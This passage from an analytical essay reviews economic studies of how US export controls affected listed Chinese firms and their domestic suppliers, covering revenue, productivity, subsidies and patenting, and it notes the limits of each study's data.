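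Several earlier studies reported that listed firms became more research-intensive, meaning that they spent more on research relative to their total assets. Hayakawa and Yang show that this ratio can rise without any increase in research, because a firm's assets shrink. If a firm spends 10 on research each year and its assets fall from 100 to 94, its research intensity rises from 10% to 10.6%. However, they followed firms only until the year after listing, which is too early to judge a long research programme, and the fall in assets they found disappeared when they used another statistical method.

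Albertson and colleagues found much larger losses, with revenue 35% lower in the first year after listing and 82% lower by the fifth. Measures of the firms' solvency did not change significantly, so the typical firm shrank but did not appear close to bankruptcy.

That sample covers only 149 of the 1,227 Chinese firms on the Entity List, because the others lacked enough data. Each firm had to keep reporting for at least three years after it was added to the list, so firms that closed are missing, which makes the harm look smaller. Any firm that secretly moved its business to a new company would make the harm look larger. The firms in the study had average revenue of about 700 million yuan ($100 million) before they were added to the list. Huawei is much larger and may have little in common with them.

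Findings on productivity also differ. Hayakawa and Yang found that revenue per worker rose after listing, while Albertson and colleagues found that it fell because revenue dropped faster than employment. The first study covers firms with traded shares over a short period, and the second includes private firms over a longer one.

None of these comparisons directly shows how much China gained or lost. If an unlisted Chinese company takes a listed company's customers, the gap between them widens even though China as a whole has lost nothing. But American suppliers also dropped unlisted Chinese customers, so the controls may have harmed the comparison firms too.

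Comparing firms within China removes the effect of China's state programme only if the programme helps restricted and unrestricted firms equally. The 23% rise in subsidies suggests that it did not, although some of the increase was probably a response to the controls. Hayakawa and Yang found that the extra money went mainly to firms whose licence applications Washington would deny by default, while firms with a better chance of a licence built up their inventories.

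### The gains went to suppliers

The best evidence for the self-reliance claim comes from Chinese companies that supply restricted firms. Crosignani and colleagues found that Chinese firms on the American lists replaced lost American suppliers with Chinese ones, so their total number of suppliers barely changed. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese makers of the products restricted in 2007 filed 361% more patents related to those products.

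That percentage is large because these suppliers had filed hardly any patents before. The increase is only 0.07 patents per supplier each year, or about one for every 14 suppliers. The researchers also had to identify suppliers from 2014 tax invoices, seven years after the rule, so some may not have been supplying the affected firms in 2007.

But other studies find a similar pattern. Cao and colleagues report that patents rose modestly in fields that supply ideas to restricted fields and fell in fields that build on the restricted ones. *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling* (Han, Jiang and Mei, 2026) finds that sanctions harmed the targeted firms and their customers but made firms further up the supply chain more productive and their inventions more original. A control can therefore damage the company it targets and still help a domestic industry that might one day replace the American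 supplier. Huawei's orders to SMIC and Chinese toolmakers are a large example.

### Patents and working products

A patent protects a new idea, which need not be cheap, reliable or ready to manufacture. Chinese engineers could patent a hundred improvements to an EUV machine before the machine printed a usable chip. A small change and a major breakthrough also each count as one patent, although researchers can partly correct for this by counting how often later patents cite each one.

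Liu and colleagues checked whether the patents in their study were mere copies. The number of applications later approved also rose, which is evidence of real inventive work because China's patent office should reject any that repeat technology already known abroad. The researchers leave open whether this work made firms more productive or lastingly raised their level of technology.

Han and colleagues find that Chinese firms patented more but earned less profit as the two countries' technologies separated, and they describe this as "reinventing the wheel". Some of that work may eventually produce good substitutes. But a firm that spends five years re-creating a part it used to import has less time to develop something new, and it would have about as many patents either way.
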